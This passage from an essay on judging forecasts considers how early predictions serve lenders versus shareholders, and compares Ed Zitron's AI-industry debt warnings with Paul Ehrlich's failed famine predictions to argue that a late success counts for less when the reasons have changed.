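How much it matters that a prediction is early depends on who uses it. Shareholders can sell at any time, so they need to know roughly when prices will fall. An insurer that lends money for ten years to build a data center only needs to know whether the borrower will fail before the loan is repaid, so a warning that comes three years early may still help. Zitron's writing about debt could be useful to such lenders even though his dates have been useless to shareholders.

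A late success should also count for less if the forecaster has changed their reasons. Luu compares Zitron to Paul Ehrlich, the biologist who warned of mass starvation in a 1968 book. Famine on that scale never came, but in 2015 Ehrlich said that his language would be even more apocalyptic if he wrote the book again. He had argued that food production couldn't keep up with the population in the 1970s, but it did, so a severe famine in 2030 wouldn't show that he had been right.

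Zitron's best chance of being proved right is that OpenAI fails because it can't pay its computing bills. He has been describing how that could happen for years, and he would deserve credit even if it happened in 2028, although it still wouldn't make him right about Gemini, Cursor or Meta. If AI shares instead collapse because of a war or another scandal, he and Marcus will have been right that prices were fragile, but not about why they fell.
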